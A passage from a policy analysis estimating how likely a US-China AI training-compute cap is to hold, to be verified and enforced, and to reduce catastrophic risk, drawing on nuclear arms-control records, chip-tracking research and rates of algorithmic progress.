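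Plan A is less optimistic about its own deal than the nuclear record would suggest. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a supplement in which one author gives the deal about a 50% chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years, equivalent to 6.7% a year. The post puts the separate risk that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force its members to act, at around 20%, and describes breakdown as the bigger and more neglected danger. The 20% covers only projects that are not stopped in time, so it implies a higher chance of an attempt. With the invented values used earlier for detection and response (d = 0.7 and r = 0.6), that chance, v, would be about 0.34.

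The yearly chance of collapse may change over time. Growing stocks of chips would raise it, and so might a new president who dislikes the deal, while better monitoring would lower it. In the scenario in *Plan A by AI 2040*, reliable lie detection eventually makes agreements more stable because anyone planning to cheat "needs an excuse" for refusing to prove otherwise. The order of the riskier and safer years has little effect on L but a large effect on what the treaty achieves. If the yearly chance of collapse is 8% for five years and 2% for the other five, the treaty has a 60% chance of surviving all ten years in either order, the same as with 5% throughout. But the cap completes an average of 7.0 years if the riskier years come first and 8.3 if they come last, and only an event tree accounts for those years.

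### Starting values for v and L

A reasonable starting value for v is 0.3, which is close to the record of treaties with Moscow and to what Plan A's figures imply. Anything from 0.1 to 0.5 is defensible. Values near 0.1 suit a treaty between two badly frightened governments that both respect the inspectors, and values near 0.5 suit a treaty that one government signed reluctantly.

For L, a 5% yearly chance of collapse is a judgement between the nuclear record and Plan A's estimate. It is above the nuclear record because AI changes faster than missiles did and the gain from leaving grows every year. That makes L 0.6, with a defensible range from 0.4 to 0.8. If d is 0.7 and r is 0.6 as before, then

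K = 0.6 × [1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.42)] = 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.50

With these inputs, the parties are more than twice as likely to abandon the cap openly as to defeat it by cheating.

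## Estimating whether violations would be found and stopped

The last calculation used invented values for timely detection (d = 0.7) and effective response (r = 0.6). Research on data centres and half a century of nuclear inspections provide a better basis for estimating d. There is less evidence for r, because it depends on what one nuclear power would dare to do to another.

### Known, new and hidden chips

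Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish three parts of compliance: preventing misuse of monitored chips, keeping newly made chips inside the monitoring system, and finding undeclared chips. These parts differ a lot in difficulty.

Checking monitored chips is fairly tractable, since inspectors know where they are. Inspectors can combine cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves, and they can rerun a declared training job to check the declaration. If doubts remain, they can have the operator switch the chips off and then check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this technically sufficient. It also keeps working if violations come to need less compute, because inspectors monitor every chip individually.

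The tools for checking a data centre while it keeps running are not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the technology Plan A needs is one to two years away. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that many agreements could work without speculative technology, though some would first need major investment. The tools could therefore be ready for a cap that takes effect at the end of 2029 if governments fund them soon.

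Audits of company records would be less intrusive but also less precise. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that robust auditing could limit the error in a company's account of its computing to about 6%, even under adversarial pressure. That is accurate enough to tell whether a company has cut the share of its compute used to improve AI capabilities from 66% to 20%, as in their example. It is not accurate enough to enforce the training cap, because 6% of the output of a million H100-equivalents adds up to 10²⁴ operations in about twelve hours, assuming here and in the rest of these calculations that chips run at 40% of their theoretical speed.

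New chips are easy to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and in the worst case governments could halt production. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home. For example, American inspectors would need access to China's own chip factories.

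Hidden chips are the hardest violation to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts, are mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary commercial buildings. Deliberate hiding makes detection harder still. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

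The figure of 10,000 is based on a single open-source study of a program by Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. The study shows that detection can work at 10,000. Detection may also work below that, because four misses are too few to show where it starts to fail, and intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

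If no new chips escape monitoring, the search for hidden ones has to succeed only once, when the treaty takes effect. After that, the hidden stock shrinks as chips wear out.

### How many chips would escape

Public sources reveal the location of only a small share of the world's AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled data on more than 500 systems and estimated that this was 10–20% of what existed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI identified facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Ownership is easier to establish than location. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the company that owns them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

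Governments could do better by demanding sales records and inspecting sites. A member of the MIRI team behind the draft treaty guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. Plan A's forecasters think governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000, which is within the MIRI team member's range.

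The same percentage will be far more chips in a few years. In the Plan A scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million. An estimate for the training cap should therefore use the stock expected at the end of 2029, not today's.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A's forecasters calculate that a covert project with the missing 1.5% of compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. They reason that compute drives progress and the project would have very little of it. In one branch of the scenario, the project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while open AI research uses roughly 100 million.

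That estimate does not apply directly to the training cap. Plan A heavily limits progress in algorithms, partly to keep new algorithms from leaking to covert projects. The training cap leaves research unrestricted, so a covert project could use every published improvement. The AI Futures Project also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

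Inspectors would also need a reliable starting count. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with 90% confidence that it lies between 1.8 and 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million, six times the top of the MIRI guess. If China declared 2.5 million, an American analyst with only this estimate could not tell whether the declaration was complete or omitted several hundred thousand.

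### Combining several methods

Inspectors could use electricity records, sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence as well as satellites. Suppose three methods each have an independent 50% chance of finding a hidden site. All three would miss it in 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases, so at least one would find it in about 88%.

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that all three fail together, perhaps because a political dispute shuts inspectors out and cuts off the records. The chance of detection falls to 0.8 × 0.875 = 70%. Adding a fourth method would raise it to 75%, while halving the chance of joint failure would raise it to 79%. No number of extra methods could bring it above 80%. (All of these inputs are invented.)

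Methods can also fail together because small sites are harder to find by almost any method. Suppose half of all hidden projects are large and half are small, and each method finds 90% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, or 50% overall. Three methods together would find 99.9% of the large projects and 27% of the small ones. That averages 64%, well below the 88% expected if the methods failed independently. A government that wants to cheat will also prefer whatever size it thinks inspectors would miss, so the estimate should give small projects more weight than their share of the world's data centres.

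### The nuclear record

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed nuclear verification and found that the strongest system for each type of treaty had no known major failures. These systems were the inspections under the INF, START and New START treaties, the global sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests, and the fuller of two inspection regimes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons.

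These systems were tested by at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and they detected every one. A perfect record over so few attempts supports only a moderately high d. For example, three detections in three attempts would give 80% under Laplace's rule. The record also omits any attempts that went undiscovered.

Weaker systems did worse. The IAEA originally focused on facilities that states declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq nearly built nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to give the IAEA wider powers in the 1990s. Every programme the IAEA missed was abandoned or discovered before it produced a weapon.

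Declared and undeclared sites still need very different values of d. At declared sites, the IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material. According to Baker, it has no comparably thorough process for finding undeclared sites and relies mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. Inspectors under the American-Russian treaties likewise visited only declared sites and left the search for secret ones to satellites and spies. An AI treaty would probably divide the work the same way.

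The 90–95% is a target, and actual performance could be lower. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that an advisory group proposed numerical goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements. The goals covered the amount of diverted material to be detected, the time allowed for detection, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. A value of d for AI needs the same details, because a 60% chance of detection means little without the size of the training run, the deadline for detecting it and the number of false accusations the parties would tolerate.

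Strong inspections are also uncommon. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Baker notes that each of the strongest nuclear verification systems followed a weaker one. The first AI treaty would have no predecessor to learn from, so d should probably start low and rise as inspectors gain experience.

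### How quickly inspectors must work

The time available for detection depends on the number of hidden chips and the size of the forbidden run. These are the times needed at 40% of theoretical speed:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 month | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 1 month |

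Satellites would have a good chance of finding a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but such a site could exceed the training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days. Nobody could discover, confirm and answer a violation that fast, so inspectors would have to find the site before the run began. The cap is therefore much stricter than any that a search for hidden chips could reliably enforce. Inspectors would have a better chance of stopping larger, more dangerous runs, since a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same site ten months.

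Daley says a system that discovers a forbidden training run after someone has trained and copied the model supplies "information, not a warning". He recommends checks during training and a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

According to Baker, the IAEA tries to visit declared sites often enough to catch a diversion before the state could finish a weapon. This typically means a visit every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. Critics say these intervals are out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster. For a registered cluster of 10,000 chips, even weekly visits would be too rare, so inspectors would need continuous monitoring.

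An invented example shows how strongly d depends on the deadline. Suppose inspectors have a 5% chance each month of discovering a hidden project. They would have a 25% chance of finding it within 5.7 months, the time available in Gan's model if the cheating starts two years into a pause. The chance rises to 46% if the cheating starts at once, because the model then gives them 12 months. If a project needed ten years, as in Plan A, the chance would exceed 99%.

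The ten-year figure is too optimistic because the monthly chance of detection would fall below 5% over time. Projects that go undetected for their first year tend to be the better hidden ones.

### False alarms

Searching for hidden sites also produces false alarms, and searching for smaller sites produces more of them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. For those that draw more than 1 megawatt, the estimate is 1,325 to 30,000.

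Suppose a method for finding one hidden site among 1,000 candidates has a 90% chance of flagging it and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the others. It would produce about ten false alarms, and each alarm would have only about an 8% chance of being real. With 20,000 candidates, there would be about 200 false alarms, and that chance would fall below half a percent. If a treaty allowed seven inspections a year, the number the United States wanted for the test ban in 1963, inspectors could check most of the alarms with 1,000 candidates but almost none with 20,000.

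The usual solution is to screen with a cheap method and confirm with a more expensive one, which Baker compares to pooled testing for a disease. If a second, independent method with the same error rates checks every alarm, a site flagged by both has an 89% chance of being a real violation when there are 1,000 candidates and 29% when there are 20,000. But requiring two alarms lowers the chance of detection from 90% to 81%. Acting on any single alarm raises the chance of detection but produces more false alarms. The earlier figure of 88% assumed that one alarm out of three methods was enough, which would nearly triple the number of false alarms if each method had a 1% false-alarm rate.

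The parties also have to decide how much evidence justifies an accusation. The IAEA can report a state simply because it cannot verify that the state is complying, but Baker finds that in practice the agency seems to save reports for cases with fairly clear evidence of serious violations. This protects honest states and the agency's credibility but delays reports about dishonest states. In a treaty between rivals, a false accusation could lead the accuser to withdraw even though both sides were complying. An estimator who assumes very sensitive inspections should therefore lower L, the chance that the cap lasts, slightly to account for this risk.

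### Whether anyone would act

Suppose inspectors find a secret training site in time. The response works only if the other government believes the evidence, decides to act, and picks an action that ends the training. Each step has its own probability, given the ones before:

r = P(believes) × P(acts | believes) × P(works | acts)

With values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, which are judgements, r is 0.39.

Treaty bodies would probably do little to stop violations. The IAEA reports serious cases to the UN Security Council and leaves states to decide how to respond, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty specifies no penalties. The United States and China can each veto action in the Security Council. The consensus rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues could also let the accused country block action. The injured country would therefore have to respond largely by itself.

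Great powers have a poor record of stopping each other's treaty violations. Moscow seriously violated four of the treaties discussed earlier, and no American response stopped any of these violations within a year of its exposure. With no successes in four cases, Laplace's rule gives an r of 17%. Countries weaker than the Soviet Union are easier to pressure, but none of the parties to the training cap is weak.

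There is reason to expect a better result for AI. A member of the MIRI team argues that leaders who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone would go to extreme lengths to stop it, including destroying another country's AI infrastructure. This is plausible for a project close to superintelligence, but much less plausible for a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Few presidents would attack a nuclear power over a familiar kind of model, so r should be lower for smaller violations.

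Milder penalties agreed in advance would help with these cases because they are easier to impose. A government that can only ignore a violation or abandon the treaty may well ignore it. Daley suggests tighter inspections and suspending access to each other's markets. Plan A creates a stronger threat by placing data centres close to the rival's territory, which the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* calls "mutually assured compute destruction". This could raise r substantially if both governments accepted it.

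### What the two governments might accept

These estimates assume that inspectors get the access they need. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper whose authors include American and Chinese scholars, explores what kinds of checks might suit both countries. It proposes turning broad safety goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Koopmanschap and Barten's survey includes likely candidates for each, such as on-site inspectors, cryptographic proofs of what a training run did, and monitoring devices in data centres.

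Shih and colleagues say that some of these mechanisms are more developed than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies. The paper is evidence that experts from both countries can work on the problem together, but neither government has offered to admit inspectors.

The incident channel from the September talks is much less ambitious. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), it would cover AI incidents that threaten national security and rely on each country to report its own incidents. It could still give officials practice in judging each other's technical evidence, which would make them quicker to believe a real warning later.

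Governments' current reluctance to accept inspections already lowers s, so lowering d by the full amount for the same reason would double-count it. But governments can agree to inspections and then dispute which buildings the inspectors may enter, and the estimate of d should account for that.

### Values for the training cap

For registered chips, a d of 0.9 is reasonable if inspectors have continuous access. It matches the lower end of the IAEA's target for declared sites.

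For hidden chips, the example with large and small projects gave a 64% chance of discovery. A 20% chance that all methods fail together reduces this to 51%. If a fifth of the discoveries also come too late, d is about 0.4. This estimate applies to runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and d would be lower for runs barely above the cap.

If two thirds of attempts use hidden chips and one third use registered ones, as in the earlier two-route example, the average d is 0.57. Anything from 0.3 to 0.8 is defensible. For r, 0.4 is a judgement between the poor record of responses to Moscow and the higher stakes of AI, with a defensible range from 0.15 to 0.7. Keeping v = 0.3 and L = 0.6 gives

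K = 0.6 × [1 − 0.3 × (1 − 0.57 × 0.4)] = 0.46

This is only slightly below the 0.50 that the invented values gave. If v stays at 0.3, K can range only from 0.42, with no detection or response, to 0.6, with both perfect. But v may rise, because with these values a cheater has only a 23% chance of being caught and stopped, and a government that knew this would be more tempted to cheat. If v rises to 0.5, the top of its defensible range, K falls to 0.37.

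## Estimating whether the restricted activity drives the risk

Effectiveness, E, is the share of baseline risk that disappears if both countries obey the training cap for the whole ten years. No country has ever halted AI training, so the evidence for E is indirect. It helps to split the factor into three questions:

- What share of the baseline risk comes from systems that only a forbidden training run could produce when the treaty takes effect? Call this f.
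- What share of that risk does the cap move past the end of 2039, because legal runs cannot reach the same capabilities sooner? Call this m.
- If the capabilities do arrive within the period, what share of the remaining risk has the extra time removed, because people used it to make AI safer? Call this u.

Together they give

E = f × [m + (1 − m) × u]

With the invented values f = 0.8, m = 0.5 and u = 0.2, E is 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.48.

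### Caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

The caps in current proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a global ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, about the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later, though better methods had made it a looser limit by then. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, give 10²⁵ as an example of an initial ceiling. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would both allow much larger runs. Most of these figures come from a comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten:

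| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Ban on computers faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* | 10²⁴ FLOP | A lower level, not specified | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

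The speed limits set a minimum time for a large run. A computer at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would need about three years to perform 10²⁷ operations, and one at Aguirre's limit would need about four months.

All these caps are probably well below what companies will be doing when a treaty takes effect. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, puts frontier training runs in 2025 at roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest runs would reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2029, when the training cap is due to start. That would be about 100,000 times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and 100 times a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

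The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using the models that companies had already trained. A new model would therefore add danger mainly if it were more capable than the best models of 2029. To estimate m, we need to know how long it would be before a legal training run could match what 10²⁹ FLOP could do in 2029.

### How fast a cap erodes

A fixed cap gets looser every year as training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, then after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can do what once took 10²⁴ × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²⁵. More generally, if a capability first takes D operations, the cap holds it back for

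log(D ÷ cap) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

years.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. It covered only pre-training, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from general data. The most recent compilation, in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), still puts progress on a fixed set of tasks at about threefold a year, but notes that sources disagree by an order of magnitude. Estimates that include later phases of training tend to be higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds rates of 16 to 60 in recent data and predicts about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to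 200.

| Yearly improvement | Basis | What 10²⁴ FLOP can match after three years | Years to match 10²⁷ | Years to match 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of both intervals | 8 × 10²⁴ | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| 3× | Tadepalli | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁷ | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 20× | MIRI, expected rate | 8 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 60× | MIRI, highest headline figure | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 | 2.8 |

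The highest rates are the least reliable. MIRI's method takes a benchmark score, finds the smallest training run that had reached it by each date, and measures how fast that minimum falls. Depending on the score, it falls by a factor of 2 to almost 30,000 a year. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress*, a critic objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and that newer models make up for smaller training runs by using more computation when people run them. The critic still thought threefold was too low, and predicted that the computation needed for one high score would fall about thirteenfold in the next year.

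Progress under a cap could be slower or faster than these historical rates. One reason to expect slower progress is that developers often catch up by copying. In distillation, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training computation. At that ratio, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could nearly match a model that took 3 × 10²⁵. Aguirre would close this gap by counting the larger model's computation towards the smaller model's total, but the training cap has no such rule. Once copying has brought legal models up to the level of the best existing ones, it helps much less because there is no stronger model to copy, so erosion could slow down just as it starts to create new dangers.

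Progress may also depend on training runs getting larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at a scale of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. In the study's extrapolation to larger runs, the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and data explained most of the measured progress from 2017 to 2023. Both changes help more at larger scales, so some of the apparent progress from new inventions came from growth in training runs, which a cap would stop. Epoch AI calculates that the study implies an improvement of only 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. However, the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study does not measure gains from better data or post-training.

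Progress would speed up if AI systems took over the research. Tadepalli models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating without any new chips or human researchers. This requires fast enough growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the amount of research AI produces per unit of computation. The explosion occurs in 49% of simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The training cap does not restrict the computation in this model, which is used to run AI systems as researchers. But Tadepalli extrapolates AI's growing abilities from years when training runs were also growing, so a cap should make an explosion less likely than 49%.

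We can turn these rates into a rough value for m. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, legal runs would need to improve by a factor of 10⁵, or 3.2 times a year, to match a 10²⁹ FLOP run within ten years. If the logarithm of the yearly rate follows a bell curve that fits Epoch AI's best guess and interval, there is an 18% chance that the rate stays below 3.2 and the cap holds for the whole decade. The same calculation gives 14% for a cap of 10²⁵ and 7% for a cap of 10²⁷. Making the cap a thousand times stricter, from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴, therefore adds only 11 percentage points. If serious danger begins only at a hundred times the 2029 frontier, the chance for the 10²⁴ cap rises to 29%.

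### Whether the cap would slow research

AI researchers need computation for their experiments, so a cap on computation might also slow the progress that erodes the cap. A 2025 study by Barnett tested this idea by cataloguing 36 pre-training improvements used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier versions they were based on. For each improvement, Barnett added up the computation used in all the experiments in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware.

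Most of the innovations needed surprisingly little computation. The experiments behind the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible amount, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same mathematics. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the computation that trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The MIRI team estimates from the same data that about two thirds would have been possible with 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored.

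The study may understate how much computation researchers need. It leaves out failed experiments, much of the later testing at larger scales, and everything companies keep secret. But researchers with less computation would use it more carefully and might look for ideas that need less of it.

These needs are also growing, by about 2.5 times a year for innovations that require a measurable amount of computation. If the trend continues, their median will reach about 10²⁴ operations in 2028. The training cap is also 10²⁴ operations, but it applies to each training run, whereas Barnett adds up every run in a paper. A team could stay within the cap and still use far more than 10²⁴ operations on a project. The cap would mainly prevent researchers from discovering methods that work only in very large runs, and would do little to slow other research.

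### Dangers outside the cap

Some of the baseline risk does not depend on new large training runs. For example, a model can become more capable by computing for longer before it answers. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises an August 2025 analysis that found that models trained to reason this way were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that dangerous amounts of such computation might require large clusters that inspectors already monitor. But the training cap would not limit this computation, so the inspectors would have no rule to enforce. A limit on computing speed, like Aguirre's, could cover both training and use.

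Using a model also gets cheaper over time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how quickly the cost of running open models falls, then removes the effect of cheaper hardware to estimate how many fewer operations a given problem takes. Needing fewer operations would let people run more copies of an existing model on the same number of chips, or let each copy compute for longer.

Developers can also improve an existing model through post-training, the training that follows pre-training. GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to another analysis listed by Epoch AI. The training cap bans post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knows how much more dangerous a run of that size could make one of the best models of 2029, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data to establish a trend. The treaty would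 also need to add up successive runs on the same model, or developers could get around the limit by splitting a large run into smaller ones.

Models that exist before the treaty can be dangerous without further training. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 and think it infeasible to stop people from using the ones whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public. Running such a model takes only a few chips, even though training it may take tens of thousands. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte. The 16 H100s that the draft leaves unmonitored have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so anyone with such a cluster could run one without inspectors knowing. A government also has no reliable way to prove that it has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

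These gaps make f depend heavily on what happens before 2030. If companies have by then trained a model that can help terrorists cause mass death or can automate AI research, much of the risk is outside the cap's reach. A high f suits an estimator who mainly worries about losing control of systems more capable than any in 2029, and a low f suits one who mainly worries about terrorists using existing models. A value of 0.6 is a reasonable judgement, and anything from 0.3 to 0.85 is defensible.

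### The dispute over compute thresholds

By 2024, researchers disagreed about whether training compute is a good measure of danger. Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued that the compute thresholds in American and European rules were short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that need closer examination, but thought other evidence should determine what to do about those models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) took a similar position in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calling the size of a pre-training run "sometimes a proxy for risk" and expecting that agreements might later need to cover post-training and the use of models.

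The defence of thresholds as filters does not apply to a simple training cap. A regulator that uses a threshold to select models for examination can still apply other rules to smaller ones, but the cap is the only rule in its scheme, so every danger below the threshold lowers E. To address this, more recent proposals include lowering the cap over time, restricting research, or testing what models can do.

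A cap that falls over time could keep up with better methods. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly revise the cap using a broad set of capability tests. The panel would lower it if a new model reached a given score with less computation than any earlier model. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China agree to it.

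Lowering the cap raises E but lowers K, because a lower cap is harder to enforce. If methods improved tenfold a year, the cap would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²¹ FLOP within three years. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could exceed the lower cap in less than two days. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to be the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds drop.

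Limits on research would slow the erosion itself. The draft restricts work on much more capable or efficient general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only methods from an approved list. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that without some research restrictions, restraint would probably last no more than a few months.

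If such limits worked, they would matter more than the exact level of the cap. One member of the MIRI team guesses that algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its current rate if the top 500 researchers stopped working on it. On a log scale, that would cut a tenfold yearly improvement to about 2.2-fold. If we slow the whole bell curve in the same way, the chance that a 10²⁴ cap holds until the end of 2039 rises from 18% to 82%.

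That calculation assumes governments could enforce the limits for ten years. Secret state research may be as hard to inspect as a military data centre, and tracking human researchers would achieve little once AI systems could do their work. A single discovery could also undo years of restraint. The draft cites an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

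A treaty could instead limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that tests can also miss dangers nobody has thought to look for, so they would use tests to adjust the cap rather than as the main trigger for a pause. The draft includes a limited capability trigger, which lets the technical body order a halt to a monitored run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP if the run shows worrying abilities. This would catch some dangerous models below the cap, but only among new runs that developers had declared.

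### When delay lowers risk

Suppose the first superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if developers built it with the safety methods of 2030, and that safety research halves this chance every five years (both figures are invented). A five-year delay would reduce the chance to 10%, and a ten-year delay to 5%. If safety research made no progress, the chance would remain 20% however long the delay.

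Postponing a catastrophe still has some value because people live safely through the extra years. But an estimate that stops in 2039 exaggerates that value by counting any later catastrophe as avoided.

Delaying larger models does less to reduce risks that recur every year. If existing models gave terrorists a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, the chance over ten years would be about 5% whether or not anyone trained larger models. The delay would help only if governments used the time to improve defences, for example against engineered diseases.

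Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough. They want the option of a halt lasting decades, because nobody knows how hard it will be to make superintelligence reliably safe. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require safety researchers to have a record of solving problems over many years and to broadly agree on which methods work. Governments could also use the time to prepare for mass unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.

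One objection is that a short pause could be enough if AI systems do much of the safety research. According to the draft, however, early systems may be untrustworthy or unable to solve the problem, and systems capable of solving it may already be dangerous. This is a good reason not to rely on a short pause, but it does not show that a long one would be productive.

A long pause may lead researchers to spend years on the wrong safety problems, which weakens the case for it. According to the draft, much harder problems are likely to appear only in very advanced systems, which researchers could not build during the pause. They could still study existing models, develop theory and practise on smaller systems. How much this would achieve is one of the main uncertainties in estimating u.

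The treaty could make the time more useful by funding safety research, giving researchers access to powerful existing models, and setting conditions for lifting the cap. The training cap in the running example does none of this. Companies that can no longer train larger models might move their researchers to efficiency work, which would erode the cap faster. Chips that accumulate during the pause could also cause a sudden jump in capability when it ends. A reasonable value for u is 0.3, with a range from 0.1 to 0.6.

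### A starting value for E

For m, the earlier calculation gave between 18% and 29%, depending on where serious danger begins. Training runs that stop growing may slow progress somewhat, while AI researchers may speed it up. A value of 0.3 gives slightly more weight to the slowdown, and anything from 0.1 to 0.7 is defensible. With f = 0.6 and u = 0.3,

E = 0.6 × [0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3] = 0.31

Setting all three factors to the low ends of their ranges gives 0.06, and setting them to the high ends gives 0.75. The three are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction, so a range from 0.1 to 0.6 is reasonable.

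Much of the benefit comes from postponing risk. If we count only the risk that safety work removes, and assume it removes 30% however long the delay lasts, E falls to 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. This figure is better for someone who cares equally about catastrophes before and after 2039.

Changing the treaty would also change E. Research limits that raised m to 0.8 would give an E of about 0.52. A looser cap of 10²⁷ with m = 0.15 would give 0.24 if f and u stayed the same, and getting both governments to sign it might be considerably easier.

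All these figures depend on no third country training the systems that the United States and China have given up. If one did, the cap would delay dangerous capabilities by less, and both m and E would be lower.

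## Estimating effects on norms and on states outside the treaty

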